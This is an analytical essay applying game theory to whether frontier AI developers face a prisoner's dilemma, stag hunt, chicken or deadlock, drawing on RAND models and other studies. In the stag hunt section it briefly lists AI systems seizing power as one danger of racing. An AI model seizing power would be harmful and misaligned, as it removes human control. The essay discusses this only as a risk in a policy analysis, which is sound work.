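# Identifying the payoff structure frontier AI developers actually face

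## Three games and the three comparisons that separate them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, and several of their leaders have also warned that the technology could end in catastrophe. Whether these companies could slow down together, and what that would take, depends on how each ranks the possible results of racing and of holding back. People usually describe this situation in terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Commentators have called it a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of chicken, and these labels are competing claims about what the companies want.

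In the simplest version, each of two developers either advances, pushing capabilities at full speed, or restrains, slowing or pausing. Most of the literature calls these choices "defect" and "cooperate". There are four possible outcomes, and a developer's payoff is the value it places on one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the standard labels T, R, P and S, for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. T is a developer's payoff when it alone advances, R when both restrain, P when both advance, and S when it alone restrains. Payoffs need not be selfish. Company leaders who care only about the good of the world may still rank T first if they trust themselves with powerful AI more than they trust their competitors.

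Real slowdowns come in degrees and involve more than two companies. The two-by-two game leaves out both facts to focus on how each developer ranks the outcomes. The table gives one developer's payoffs, from 4 for its best outcome to 1 for its worst, on the assumption that its rival ranks the outcomes the same way.

| Outcome for the developer | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
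| It advances alone | T | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Both restrain | R | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Both advance | P | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It restrains alone | S | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Finding the equilibria

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what it expects the other to do. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. We can find one by checking which reply gives the higher payoff for each choice the rival might make.

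In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival restrains, a developer gets 4 by advancing and 3 by restraining. If the rival advances, the developer gets 2 by advancing and 1 by restraining. Advancing is the best response either way, so both developers advance and each gets 2. Neither can do better by switching alone, since its payoff would drop to 1, but each would get 3 if both restrained.

In the stag hunt, hunters who all keep their posts catch a stag, but any one of them can run after a passing rabbit and spoil the hunt for the rest. *Evolution and the Social Contract* (Skyrms, 2009) gives the simpler example of two men in a boat with one oar each, where a man who rows alone just turns the boat in circles. If a developer's rival restrains, the developer gets 4 by restraining and 3 by advancing. If the rival advances, it gets 2 by advancing and 1 by restraining. Each developer's best response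 is to do what the other does, so joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria. Both developers prefer joint restraint, but they can stay stuck in the race because a developer that stops alone drops from 2 to 1.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If the rival restrains, a developer gets 4 by advancing and 3 by restraining. If the rival advances, the developer gets 2 by restraining and only 1 by advancing. The best response is therefore to do the opposite of what the rival does. In both equilibria one developer advances and the other restrains, and each developer prefers the equilibrium in which it advances.

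In Deadlock, the developers have no shared interest in restraint. The order is T, P, R, S, so the payoffs are 4 for advancing alone, 3 for a joint race, 2 for joint restraint and 1 for restraining alone. Advancing is again the best response whatever the rival does (4 against 2, then 3 against 1), so both advance, but this time they lose nothing by it because each prefers a joint race to joint restraint. A developer could rank the outcomes this way without being reckless if it thought the dangers were small and the benefits of fast progress were large.

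Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma look the same from outside, since both can appear as two companies racing. Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Drawing on Wagner, the political scientist Oye (1985) advised analysts in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that when they see conflict, they should consider deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest.

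### Three yes-or-no questions

Three comparisons between payoffs are enough to tell the four games apart.

| Question about the developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it advance if its rival restrained? (T above R) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would it advance if its rival advanced? (P above S) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it prefer joint restraint to a joint race? (R above P) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

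Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a study of why states that want peace still arm, distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt by the players' motives for defecting. Players in a stag hunt have only a defensive motive, the fear of being left exposed (P above S). Players in a prisoner's dilemma also have an offensive motive, because they would gain by exploiting a partner who cooperated (T above R). By the same reasoning, players in chicken have only the offensive motive.

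The answers fix the whole ranking only if we also assume that a developer is always better off when its rival restrains than when its rival advances (T above P, and R above S). This seems safe for competitors. Under that assumption, three of the eight possible sets of answers are contradictory and four are the games in the table. The remaining set (no, no, yes) is the case Oye calls harmony, in which each developer restrains whatever the other does and nobody needs an agreement.

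A verbal description of a situation rarely settles which game it is. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, had a language model match the entries in a large catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. Of 1,612 entries, 604 involved strategic interaction, and the model matched each of those to three games on average. They had told the model to be inclusive, which raises the average. Still, "several companies are racing to build something dangerous" fits a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock equally well until someone adds how the companies rank the outcomes.

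### What each game would take

The right remedy depends on which game developers are playing. One remedy is assurance, which is evidence that the rival is restraining itself. Another is enforcement, which means penalties that make breaking restraint unprofitable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a philosophical argument aimed mainly at states, makes the same distinction between verification, which provides information about whether others have complied, and enforcement, which changes the payoffs.

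Treat the numbers in the payoff table as amounts, not just ranks, and let q be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival restraining. In the stag hunt, the expected payoff is 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, for restraining and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, for advancing, so restraining has the higher expected payoff once q exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoffs are 1 + 2q for restraining and 2 + 2q for advancing. Advancing is better by exactly one at every value of q, so assurance alone cannot make restraint the better choice. In chicken, the expected payoffs are 2 + q for restraining and 1 + 3q for advancing, so advancing is better once q exceeds one half. Proof that a rival has stopped would therefore give a developer reason to restrain in a stag hunt but to advance in chicken.

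The assurance a player needs in a stag hunt depends on the payoffs, since q must exceed (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)). If restraining alone were a disaster, with a payoff of −7 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 50% to 90%. Jervis similarly argues that a hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. So a developer with a stag hunter's preferences may behave much like a prisoner's dilemma player if it expects that pausing alone would bankrupt it or end all its influence over the technology. Restraint is harder still with many players. *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen 1967) distinguishes many-player versions of the two games, the "isolation paradox" and the "assurance problem". According to *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond 2008), they differ only in what a player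 would do if everyone else cooperated, which depends on whether T exceeds R. In the assurance problem, a player prefers to cooperate only when all the others do, so a single holdout is enough to undo restraint.

In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance that the rival will restrain is not enough to make a developer restrain, so the payoffs have to change. Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any developer that advances while its rival restrains. The payoff from advancing alone (T) falls from 4 to 2.5, below the payoff from mutual restraint (R), which is 3, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Each developer still needs assurance that its rival will restrain, but with that assurance, restraint is now its best response. If the penalty applies to every developer that advances, the payoff from mutual advance (P) also falls, from 2 to 0.5. That is below the payoff from restraining alone (S),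 which is 1, so restraint becomes the best response whatever the rival does.

W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* treats this kind of outside authority as the only way out when the dilemma concerns a public good such as national defence. But Oye argues that players who expect to meet again can sustain restraint without such an authority, provided they can detect defection and punish it by withholding future cooperation. This requires that one round not greatly alter the payoffs of the next, a condition that Oye says surprise attack fails. A developer that expects the first company past some threshold to gain a lasting lead is in a similar position, because it has little reason to fear retaliation in later rounds.

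In Chicken, each player wants the other to yield. A developer that convinced its rival it would never slow down would get its best outcome, because the rival would then do best to give way. Oye notes that repetition can make matters worse, because each player may refuse to swerve now to build a reputation that makes the other swerve later. A credible policy of reciprocity works against this. Axelrod and Keohane (1985) point out in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* that such a policy guarantees the other side its second-best outcome if it cooperates and, in the long run, its worst if it keeps defecting.

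In deadlock, neither company wants an agreement, so neither would benefit from better verification. Governments or the public would have to impose restraint on both.

Two developers may rank the outcomes differently, so the question of which game they are in may have a different answer for each. Suppose one has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma and the other those of a stag hunt. The first advances whatever the other does. The second, if it knows this, advances too, and both end up worse off than under joint restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this mixed case as a dilemma that still has force as long as the players know each other's rankings. Assurances about the first developer's intentions would not help, because it intends to advance, but enforcement would need to constrain only that developer. If the stag hunter's rival had deadlock preferences instead,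 no agreement on restraint alone could benefit both. If a developer with chicken preferences faces one with prisoner's dilemma preferences, it holds back while the other advances.

### Which evidence bears on which comparison

The leading companies are all advancing, but that alone does little to show which game they are playing. A joint race is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma and of a deadlock, and one of the two equilibria of a stag hunt. It is evidence against chicken, but not decisive evidence, because two players who each expect the other to back down will also both race. Telling the games apart requires evidence on each comparison.

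Lobbying over rules that would bind every developer is the natural place to look for evidence of how R compares with P. A company has reason to support a rule that slows everyone equally if it is in any of the three games with a shared interest in restraint, and to oppose the rule if it is in deadlock. But few actual rules affect all developers equally, and a company may support one because it would hurt a competitor more.

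A developer's reaction to a rival's launch bears on how it ranks P against S. If it speeds up when another pulls ahead, it is acting as though it would rather race than be left behind, which fits every game in the table except chicken. The familiar argument "if we don't build it, they will" also bears only on P against S, though it seems to show more. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. The memorandum compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concluded in favour of building. It did not consider the case in which neither built. It therefore gave a reason to rank P above S but left out R, so it could not show whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock.

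Comparing T with R separates a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. This comparison is the hardest to observe because it concerns what a developer would do if its rivals held back, which seldom happens. Leaders' estimates of catastrophic risk are indirect evidence. Someone who thinks that even the only company still advancing runs a large chance of disaster has a reason to rank R above T. If racing adds to the danger, these estimates are also evidence about how R compares with P. Conditional commitments, which are promises to restrain if specified others do too, are more direct evidence. Taken at face value, such a promise ranks R above both P and T. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise in the hope that others would stop first, so how to interpret it depends largely on whether the company asks only for proof that its rivals have stopped or also for penalties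 that would hold every company, including itself, to the agreement.

The most direct evidence is what a developer does when a rival slows down. In a prisoner's dilemma it keeps going, while in a stag hunt it slows down too, but only if it believes that the rival has really slowed down and that no third company will take the rival's place.

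## Which game developers are said to be playing

Authors have argued for each of the four games, usually with countries rather than companies as the players. But a company can go bankrupt or lose its staff to a rival, and its government could impose rules on all its competitors at once. Arguments about the United States and China therefore apply only partly to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Prisoner's dilemma

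In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because a collective slowdown might reduce the danger, while anyone who slowed down alone could lose ground in business, strategy and technology.

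That description ranks joint restraint above a joint race (R above P) and racing above falling behind (P above S). It omits the third comparison, whether a lab would keep racing if all the others stopped (T above R), so it fits a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, make the missing comparison explicit. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is their term for AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being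 first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. The expected payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It accelerates alone (T) | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Both keep to the baseline (R) | 0.5A + 0.5B |
| Both accelerate (P) | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |
| It keeps to the baseline alone (S) | xA + (1 − x)B − c |

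Subtracting one line from another gives the three comparisons. R − P is c, which is always positive, and P − S is (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive too. Only T − R, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, can be positive or negative. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone then brings an advantage worth 2. If c is 1, the payoffs are T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3, a prisoner's dilemma. If c is more than 2, R exceeds T and the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the payoff ranking of a stag hunt. Despite the report's title, the prisoner's dilemma is only one of its two results. Abraham and colleagues say it holds if both countries judge that the benefits of getting to AGI first outweigh the risks.

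"Restraint" is also modest in this model. Someone builds AGI in all four outcomes, and the baseline is only a less hurried way to build it. A company could accept that kind of restraint and still refuse a pause.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Both countries can then be kept at the baseline by the threat that if either accelerates once, both will accelerate from then on. This works when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and joint restraint brings higher ordinary returns than a joint race, because a country that accelerates gives up many rounds of those higher returns. A country gives up less by accelerating as the arrival of AGI becomes more likely, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

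Repetition has a worse effect in another RAND model, Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where it intensifies competition between the United States and China. The model starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. New "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes also intensify the competition. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes the cumulative risk of an existential disaster. Both RAND studies therefore find a way out of the dilemma when the shared danger is large enough.

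Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that shared danger has no such effect once a race is under way. In this model, the first player to deploy AGI pays an investment cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader collects its value, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs every player D, including those who deployed nothing. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

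- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The difference is πV − I, so the player does better to lead whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

For example, if π is 0.8, V is 100, I is 8 and D is 500, leading is worth 80 − 100 − 8, or −28, and following is worth −100, so leading is better by 72. If D doubles to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −128 and −200, but the gap is still 72. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values of V in which leading has a negative expected payoff but is still better than following. The region runs from 10 to 135 when D is 500 and from 10 to 260 when D is 1,000, so a worse catastrophe makes it larger.

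In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda gives a similar account of firms. A catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they stayed in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would explain how a company's head could sincerely warn about AI and keep building it.

The argument gives a company a good reason to rank P above S, but it does not show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. If the rival could be relied on to wait, not deploying would mean that nobody deploys, which is worth zero by the standard Tan uses to judge whether deployment is worthwhile in itself, and zero is better than −28. So inside the suicide region, a player would rather wait if it were sure the other would wait too, as in a stag hunt. T exceeds R only above the region, where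 V is large enough to outweigh the expected loss from catastrophe.

If a developer stopped as soon as it had proof that its rivals had stopped, and faced no penalty for continuing, that would be evidence against the prisoner's dilemma. Tan's model predicts that no developer drops out while a rival is still racing, so a company that did so for safety reasons would be evidence against that model.

### Stag hunt

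Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing and change its payoffs in three steps until it becomes a stag hunt. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a joint race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
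| After counting the gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first step rests on several separate dangers. AI systems might seize power, whoever controls them might misuse them, and a country that expects to lose the race might start a war to prevent that. Repeated disruption might break down social institutions, or people might gradually hand over control to machines. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend addresses only the danger of AI systems seizing power. Racing also leaves less time for that work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them.

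The second step is to question whether the first country to build AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. A small lead may not be enough, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal the leading model, train their own on its outputs or sabotage the data centres that run it. This lowers T to the level of R. The last step raises R, on the grounds that countries that hold back together can also share safety research, agree on standards and reduce the risk of war.

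Only the last two steps change the ranking. The final step is the easiest to dispute, because it assumes joint restraint brings the benefits of cooperation that countries have not yet arranged. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the world lacks the tools to pace the frontier deliberately. Without the final step, T and R are equal, and a developer has no reason to prefer restraint.

The second step should arguably change S as well. If a lead does not bring domination, falling behind is less bad, yet S stays at 0 throughout. Raising it above 1 would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, partly because they are unsure whether human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. They also think such certainty is unrealistic,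 since a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

In one respect, the argument is weaker for companies than for countries, because a company can profit from being ahead without dominating the world. A lead of a few months can bring customers, investment and researchers, so T might exceed R even if everything in the second step is correct. But such a lead is worth less if a rival quickly copies the leading model.

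The same game also arises more simply if the chance of catastrophe is so high that a developer has no reason to advance even when nobody is chasing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues similarly that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In the terms of Katja Grace's *ai as a trojan horse race*, many people may be building AI very fast without being in a game where speed wins.

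This reading would be hardest to defend if a developer continued at full speed after getting good evidence that every serious rival had stopped.

### Chicken

Comparisons between AI and nuclear brinkmanship are common, but few authors apply the game of chicken to AI companies. Cobben and colleagues test AI models on several standard games. They match chicken to brinkmanship and the prisoner's dilemma to races to build more capable AI.

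Some comparisons of AI development to brinkmanship imply payoffs other than chicken's. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside recall that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. They use the case to argue that competitors may risk extinction rather than accept defeat. A player who does that ranks P (neither side yields) above S (yielding alone), which is the reverse of the order in chicken.

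Anyone arguing that developers are playing chicken has to show that giving way makes a developer safer. This could be true if two companies in a close race are both cutting back on safety work to stay ahead. If one drops out, the other no longer has a close rival and can be more careful. The company that dropped out gives up first place, but its risk of catastrophe falls from large to small. Each company would still prefer the other to give way.

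Tan rejects the premise by contrasting an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a side that holds its fire can expect to survive as long as both sides can retaliate, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In Tan's AGI race, the follower suffers the catastrophe along with the leader, and waiting does nothing to make the catastrophe less likely. The claim about waiting depends on how the leader would behave if the follower withdrew. In Tan's own formula, the chance of a safe system rises with the time spent on safety research, so a withdrawal that gave the leader more time for that research would reduce the danger to both.

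Abraham and colleagues also allow for this. They assume that one country accelerating creates as much risk as two, but they note that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. If the added danger harms a developer more than keeping up benefits it, the developer is better off yielding.

In Chicken, somebody should eventually give way, so the game becomes hard to defend as a model of AI development if two companies keep racing after each has seen that the other will not back down.

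### Deadlock

People whose views amount to a deadlock do not see the race as a trap. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China, rather than the West, wins global dominance in it. On this view, S is the worst outcome. That alone does not make a joint race better than joint restraint, but someone who also thinks the other risks are small has little reason to want anyone to hold back.

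Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out two more arguments for speed that bear on R and P. One is that AI could cure diseases, slow ageing and raise incomes, and it is better to have these benefits sooner. The other is that safety research needs more capable systems, both to study and to use as research assistants. If so, slowing AI down also slows safety research, and a joint pause protects less than it seems to. They reply that many protections are social. Passing laws and negotiating treaties take time, and better AI models can speed them up only so far.

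More recently, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) accepts that the danger is serious but argues, in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk to human existence. Wolajacy thinks a pause would turn into "never" for financial reasons. On this account, AI progress depends on long-run improvements in computer chips and on rapid growth in investment. That growth depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a collapse in funding that would leave progress reliant on better chips alone.

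In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also hopes for superintelligence eventually, denies that the only options are gambling now and never having the benefits. His alternative to rushing is to take the time to do the job properly. By joint restraint he means a future where the technology comes later and works, while the other writer means one where it never comes. Even someone who agreed with both about the value of those futures would need some idea of how likely a pause is to end to know whether R is above P.

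The financial argument may be stronger for companies than for humanity. Axios attributed about 40% of the US stock market's value to expectations about AI and called the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. A company that has borrowed or raised money on the promise of rapid growth could suffer badly from a pause, even if all its competitors paused at the same time. Its leaders might believe that joint restraint would be better for the world but worse for the company.

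Which game a developer is playing can also depend on its time horizon. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies how people and AI models play a simulated race between two companies. In each round, a company's payoff is 2.4 for unsafe development against a safe rival, 2.0 if both are unsafe, 1.0 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone, which is the ranking of a deadlock. But over the whole race, unsafe choices build up a risk that can wipe out everything a company has earned, along with the prize of 100 for finishing first. A manager who looks only at the next quarter could therefore be in a deadlock while the company's founder, looking ten years ahead, is in one of the other games.

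If a company supported a rule that slowed every developer equally, and expected the rule to pass and to cost it money, its support would be hard to reconcile with deadlock. A sharp fall in investment followed by a recovery would also count against wolajacy's version.

### Developers who differ

All the models so far give both players the same ranking of outcomes. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since one country may gain more from being first, be better at shifting the risks onto others, or see the risks differently. In their model, with the numbers used earlier, a developer that puts the harm from catastrophe at 1 has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, while an equally selfish and rational developer that puts it at 3 has those of a stag hunt.

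Differences in trust have a similar effect. Tan considers a player who believes its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. For this player, the advantage of leading over following grows by D, the cost of catastrophe, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". If the player gives itself a 0.8 chance of a safe system and its rival 0.7, and D is 500, the premium is 50 and the advantage of leading rises from 72 to 122. Because D no longer cancels out, the player wants to build AGI first more strongly the worse the catastrophe would be, so the developer that worries most about AI may also race hardest. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, though they cannot all be right about being the safest.

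The companies responded somewhat differently when Amodei published an essay in September 2026 urging frontier developers to slow down deliberately. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Altman and Musk quickly backed the call, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously. This is slight evidence about their preferences, because endorsing an essay is easy and Goertzel doubted that even Amodei's proposal was meant to succeed.

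The mixed reading is probably the most realistic, but it is also the hardest to disprove, because anyone can explain a company's behaviour by assigning that company its own preferences. To be useful, the reading has to specify each company's preferences in advance. If the companies then all reacted the same way to the same rule or the same rival's pause, despite their different finances and stated fears, there would be little reason to keep it.

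### Where the readings part

The RAND model can produce all four games with small changes to a developer's beliefs. In every row of the table, A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The first two rows use the model unchanged. In the third, a second racer can add to the danger, and the fourth adds a penalty for the delay that comes with joint restraint.

| What the developer believes | T | R | P | S | Game |
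|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing costs 1, however many race | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing costs 3, however many race | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| One racer costs 1, two cost 4 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | Chicken |
| Racing costs 1, joint delay costs 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Deadlock |

R is higher than P in every reading except deadlock. People who favor the deadlock reading think the danger is small, that a pause would do little to reduce it, or that a pause would be very hard to end. These are partly questions of fact, and evidence about how safety research progresses or how investors respond to a delay could settle some of them.

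The prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt in that the payoff for advancing while others stop (T) is higher than the payoff when everyone stops (R). People disagree about which game applies to AI developers because they disagree about what a lone leader would win and risk. A developer will be tempted to advance when others stop if it expects a lasting lead and trusts its own safety work, but not if it expects rivals to catch up within months or fears its own systems.

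The ranking of P and S distinguishes chicken from the other games. It depends on whether a company that drops out makes the race safer, and on what happens to the company afterwards. If the remaining developers go just as fast without it, the company has given up its influence for nothing. If they slow down because they have one fewer competitor to fear, dropping out may be worth the loss of influence.

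People also disagree about which developers must hold back for restraint to count as joint. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for an international effort, and Axios reported that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing alone would give China the lead. A company with that fear would still see a pause by every American developer as slowing alone. It could refuse such a pause but be willing to join one that included Chinese developers, so its answer to a proposal shows how it ranks the outcomes only if the proposal covers everyone it regards as a rival.

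## What choices can reveal about payoffs

Economists often infer what people want from what they do, a method called revealed preference that Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, she reveals a preference for apples. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, reports a reading on which Samuelson aimed to derive the theory of consumer demand without relying on anything unobservable. Economists can also check the inferred preference against later choices. If the shopper later takes pears when apples are on offer at the same price, no fixed strict ranking can explain both purchases.

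The inference works because the observer knows what else the shopper could have bought, and because the shopper gets whatever she picks. A frontier developer picks only its own pace, and its rival's choice determines whether advancing yields T or P. Advancing is therefore a gamble, and how good it looks depends on what the developer expects its rival to do. *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference, and that games show especially clearly why they cannot avoid referring to people's states of mind. A more modest conclusion is that a choice in a game is evidence about preferences and beliefs together, so learning about one requires knowing something about the other.

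### Preferences and beliefs together

Let a stand for T − R, the developer's gain from advancing if its rival restrains, and b for P − S, its gain from advancing if its rival advances too. If the developer gives its rival a probability q of restraining, advancing has the higher expected payoff when

qa + (1 − q)b > 0.

In a prisoner's dilemma and in a deadlock, a and b are both positive, so the condition always holds. In a stag hunt, a is negative and b is positive, so the condition becomes q < b/(b − a). With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, that threshold is one half. In chicken, a is positive and b is negative, so the condition becomes q > b/(b − a).

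The table gives the expected gain from advancing for a developer that distrusts its rival and for one that trusts it. The developer restrains if the expected gain is negative.

| Game | a | b | Gain if q = 0.2 | Gain if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | −1 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Chicken | 1 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Deadlock | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When q is 0.2, developers in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock and a stag hunt all advance. The gains differ in size, but an outsider sees only the choice, so the three explanations are observationally equivalent (they predict the same behaviour).

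When q rises to 0.8, the stag hunter stops racing and the other two do not. Distinguishing a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock therefore requires a large enough change in what the rival does or in what the developer believes it will do. If restraining alone would be so bad that a stag hunter stops only when q reaches 0.9, it would keep racing as q rose from 0.2 to 0.8, just as a player in a prisoner's dilemma would. So a developer that keeps racing after a rival's half-credible promise to slow down has revealed very little about its preferences.

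The game theorist Ken Binmore, whose views Lehtinen criticises, proposes to determine a player's payoffs by asking what it would do if it knew the other had cooperated, and what it would do if it knew the other had defected. The answers give the signs of a and b. Lehtinen objects that players in the actual game don't know each other's choices in advance, so these questions are about a different game. That is a fair objection to defining payoffs by choices, but cases in which an AI developer knows its rival has stopped are still informative about the developer's payoffs.

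Comparing R with P is harder, and no amount of variation in beliefs helps. If a developer in the prisoner's dilemma gets 1.5 less whenever its rival restrains, whatever the developer itself does, T falls from 4 to 2.5 and R from 3 to 1.5, while P and S stay at 2 and 1. The order is now T, P, R, S, which makes the game a deadlock. But a and b are both still 1, so the developer still makes the same choice at every value of q.

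*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) gives the general version. If we add to a player's payoffs an amount that depends only on what the others do, the equilibria don't change, but how good they are for the players can change completely. The paper calls this part of a game its nonstrategic component. Once a and b are fixed, companies that regret racing differ from companies content to race only in that component, so we couldn't distinguish the two cases with more data on how each company sets its own pace.

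No company can choose alone between joint restraint and a joint race, because moving from one to the other changes two companies' actions at once. A company can therefore reveal which it prefers only through acts meant to change every company's behavior, such as lobbying for a binding rule or signing an agreement.

However, the gap in the evidence is smaller than it looks if a developer is always better off when its rival shows restraint. This assumption places T above P and R above S. A developer that would stop if its rival stopped ranks R above T, so it must also prefer joint restraint (R) to a joint race (P). A developer that would yield to a racing rival ranks S above P, so it must also rank R above P. Choices fail to settle whether R ranks above P only for developers that would advance whatever their rivals did.

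### What economists learn from many games

Economists who study competition face a similar problem when they try to infer profits from firms' decisions to enter a market. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), following Bresnahan and Reiss, start from the standard statistical model of one person's choice and let the value of an option depend on what other players do. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) sets out the simplest version. A firm's profit from entering is a base amount that depends on things the economist can measure, such as the town's population, plus an amount δ if the rival also enters, plus a term the economist cannot see. Data from many towns that differ in the measurable things then provide evidence about both the base amount and δ.

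If we read "enter" as "advance", δ is b − a, the change in a developer's gain from advancing when its rival advances too. δ must be positive in a stag hunt and negative in chicken, but it can be either in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. So a finding that developers gain more from advancing when their rivals advance would rule out chicken but not the other three games.

Estimating δ is difficult when a game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose a town can support one car dealer but not two. The theory implies that one of two firms will open there, but not which. Bresnahan and Reiss dealt with this by predicting only the number of dealers, which is the same in both equilibria. That works less well for a stag hunt, where the two equilibria are a joint race and joint restraint, because grouping them together would discard the difference that matters most.

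Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a model of this kind incomplete because the payoffs do not determine a single outcome. Economists can still find the range of payoffs that fit the data without assuming how players settle on one equilibrium. de Paula illustrates this with an example from Jovanovic, restated here as two firms deciding whether to adopt a technology. Each firm's cost of adopting is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each gets a benefit v, less than 1, only if both adopt. It is always an equilibrium for neither firm to adopt. If both costs are below v, which happens with probability v², it is also an equilibrium for both to adopt.

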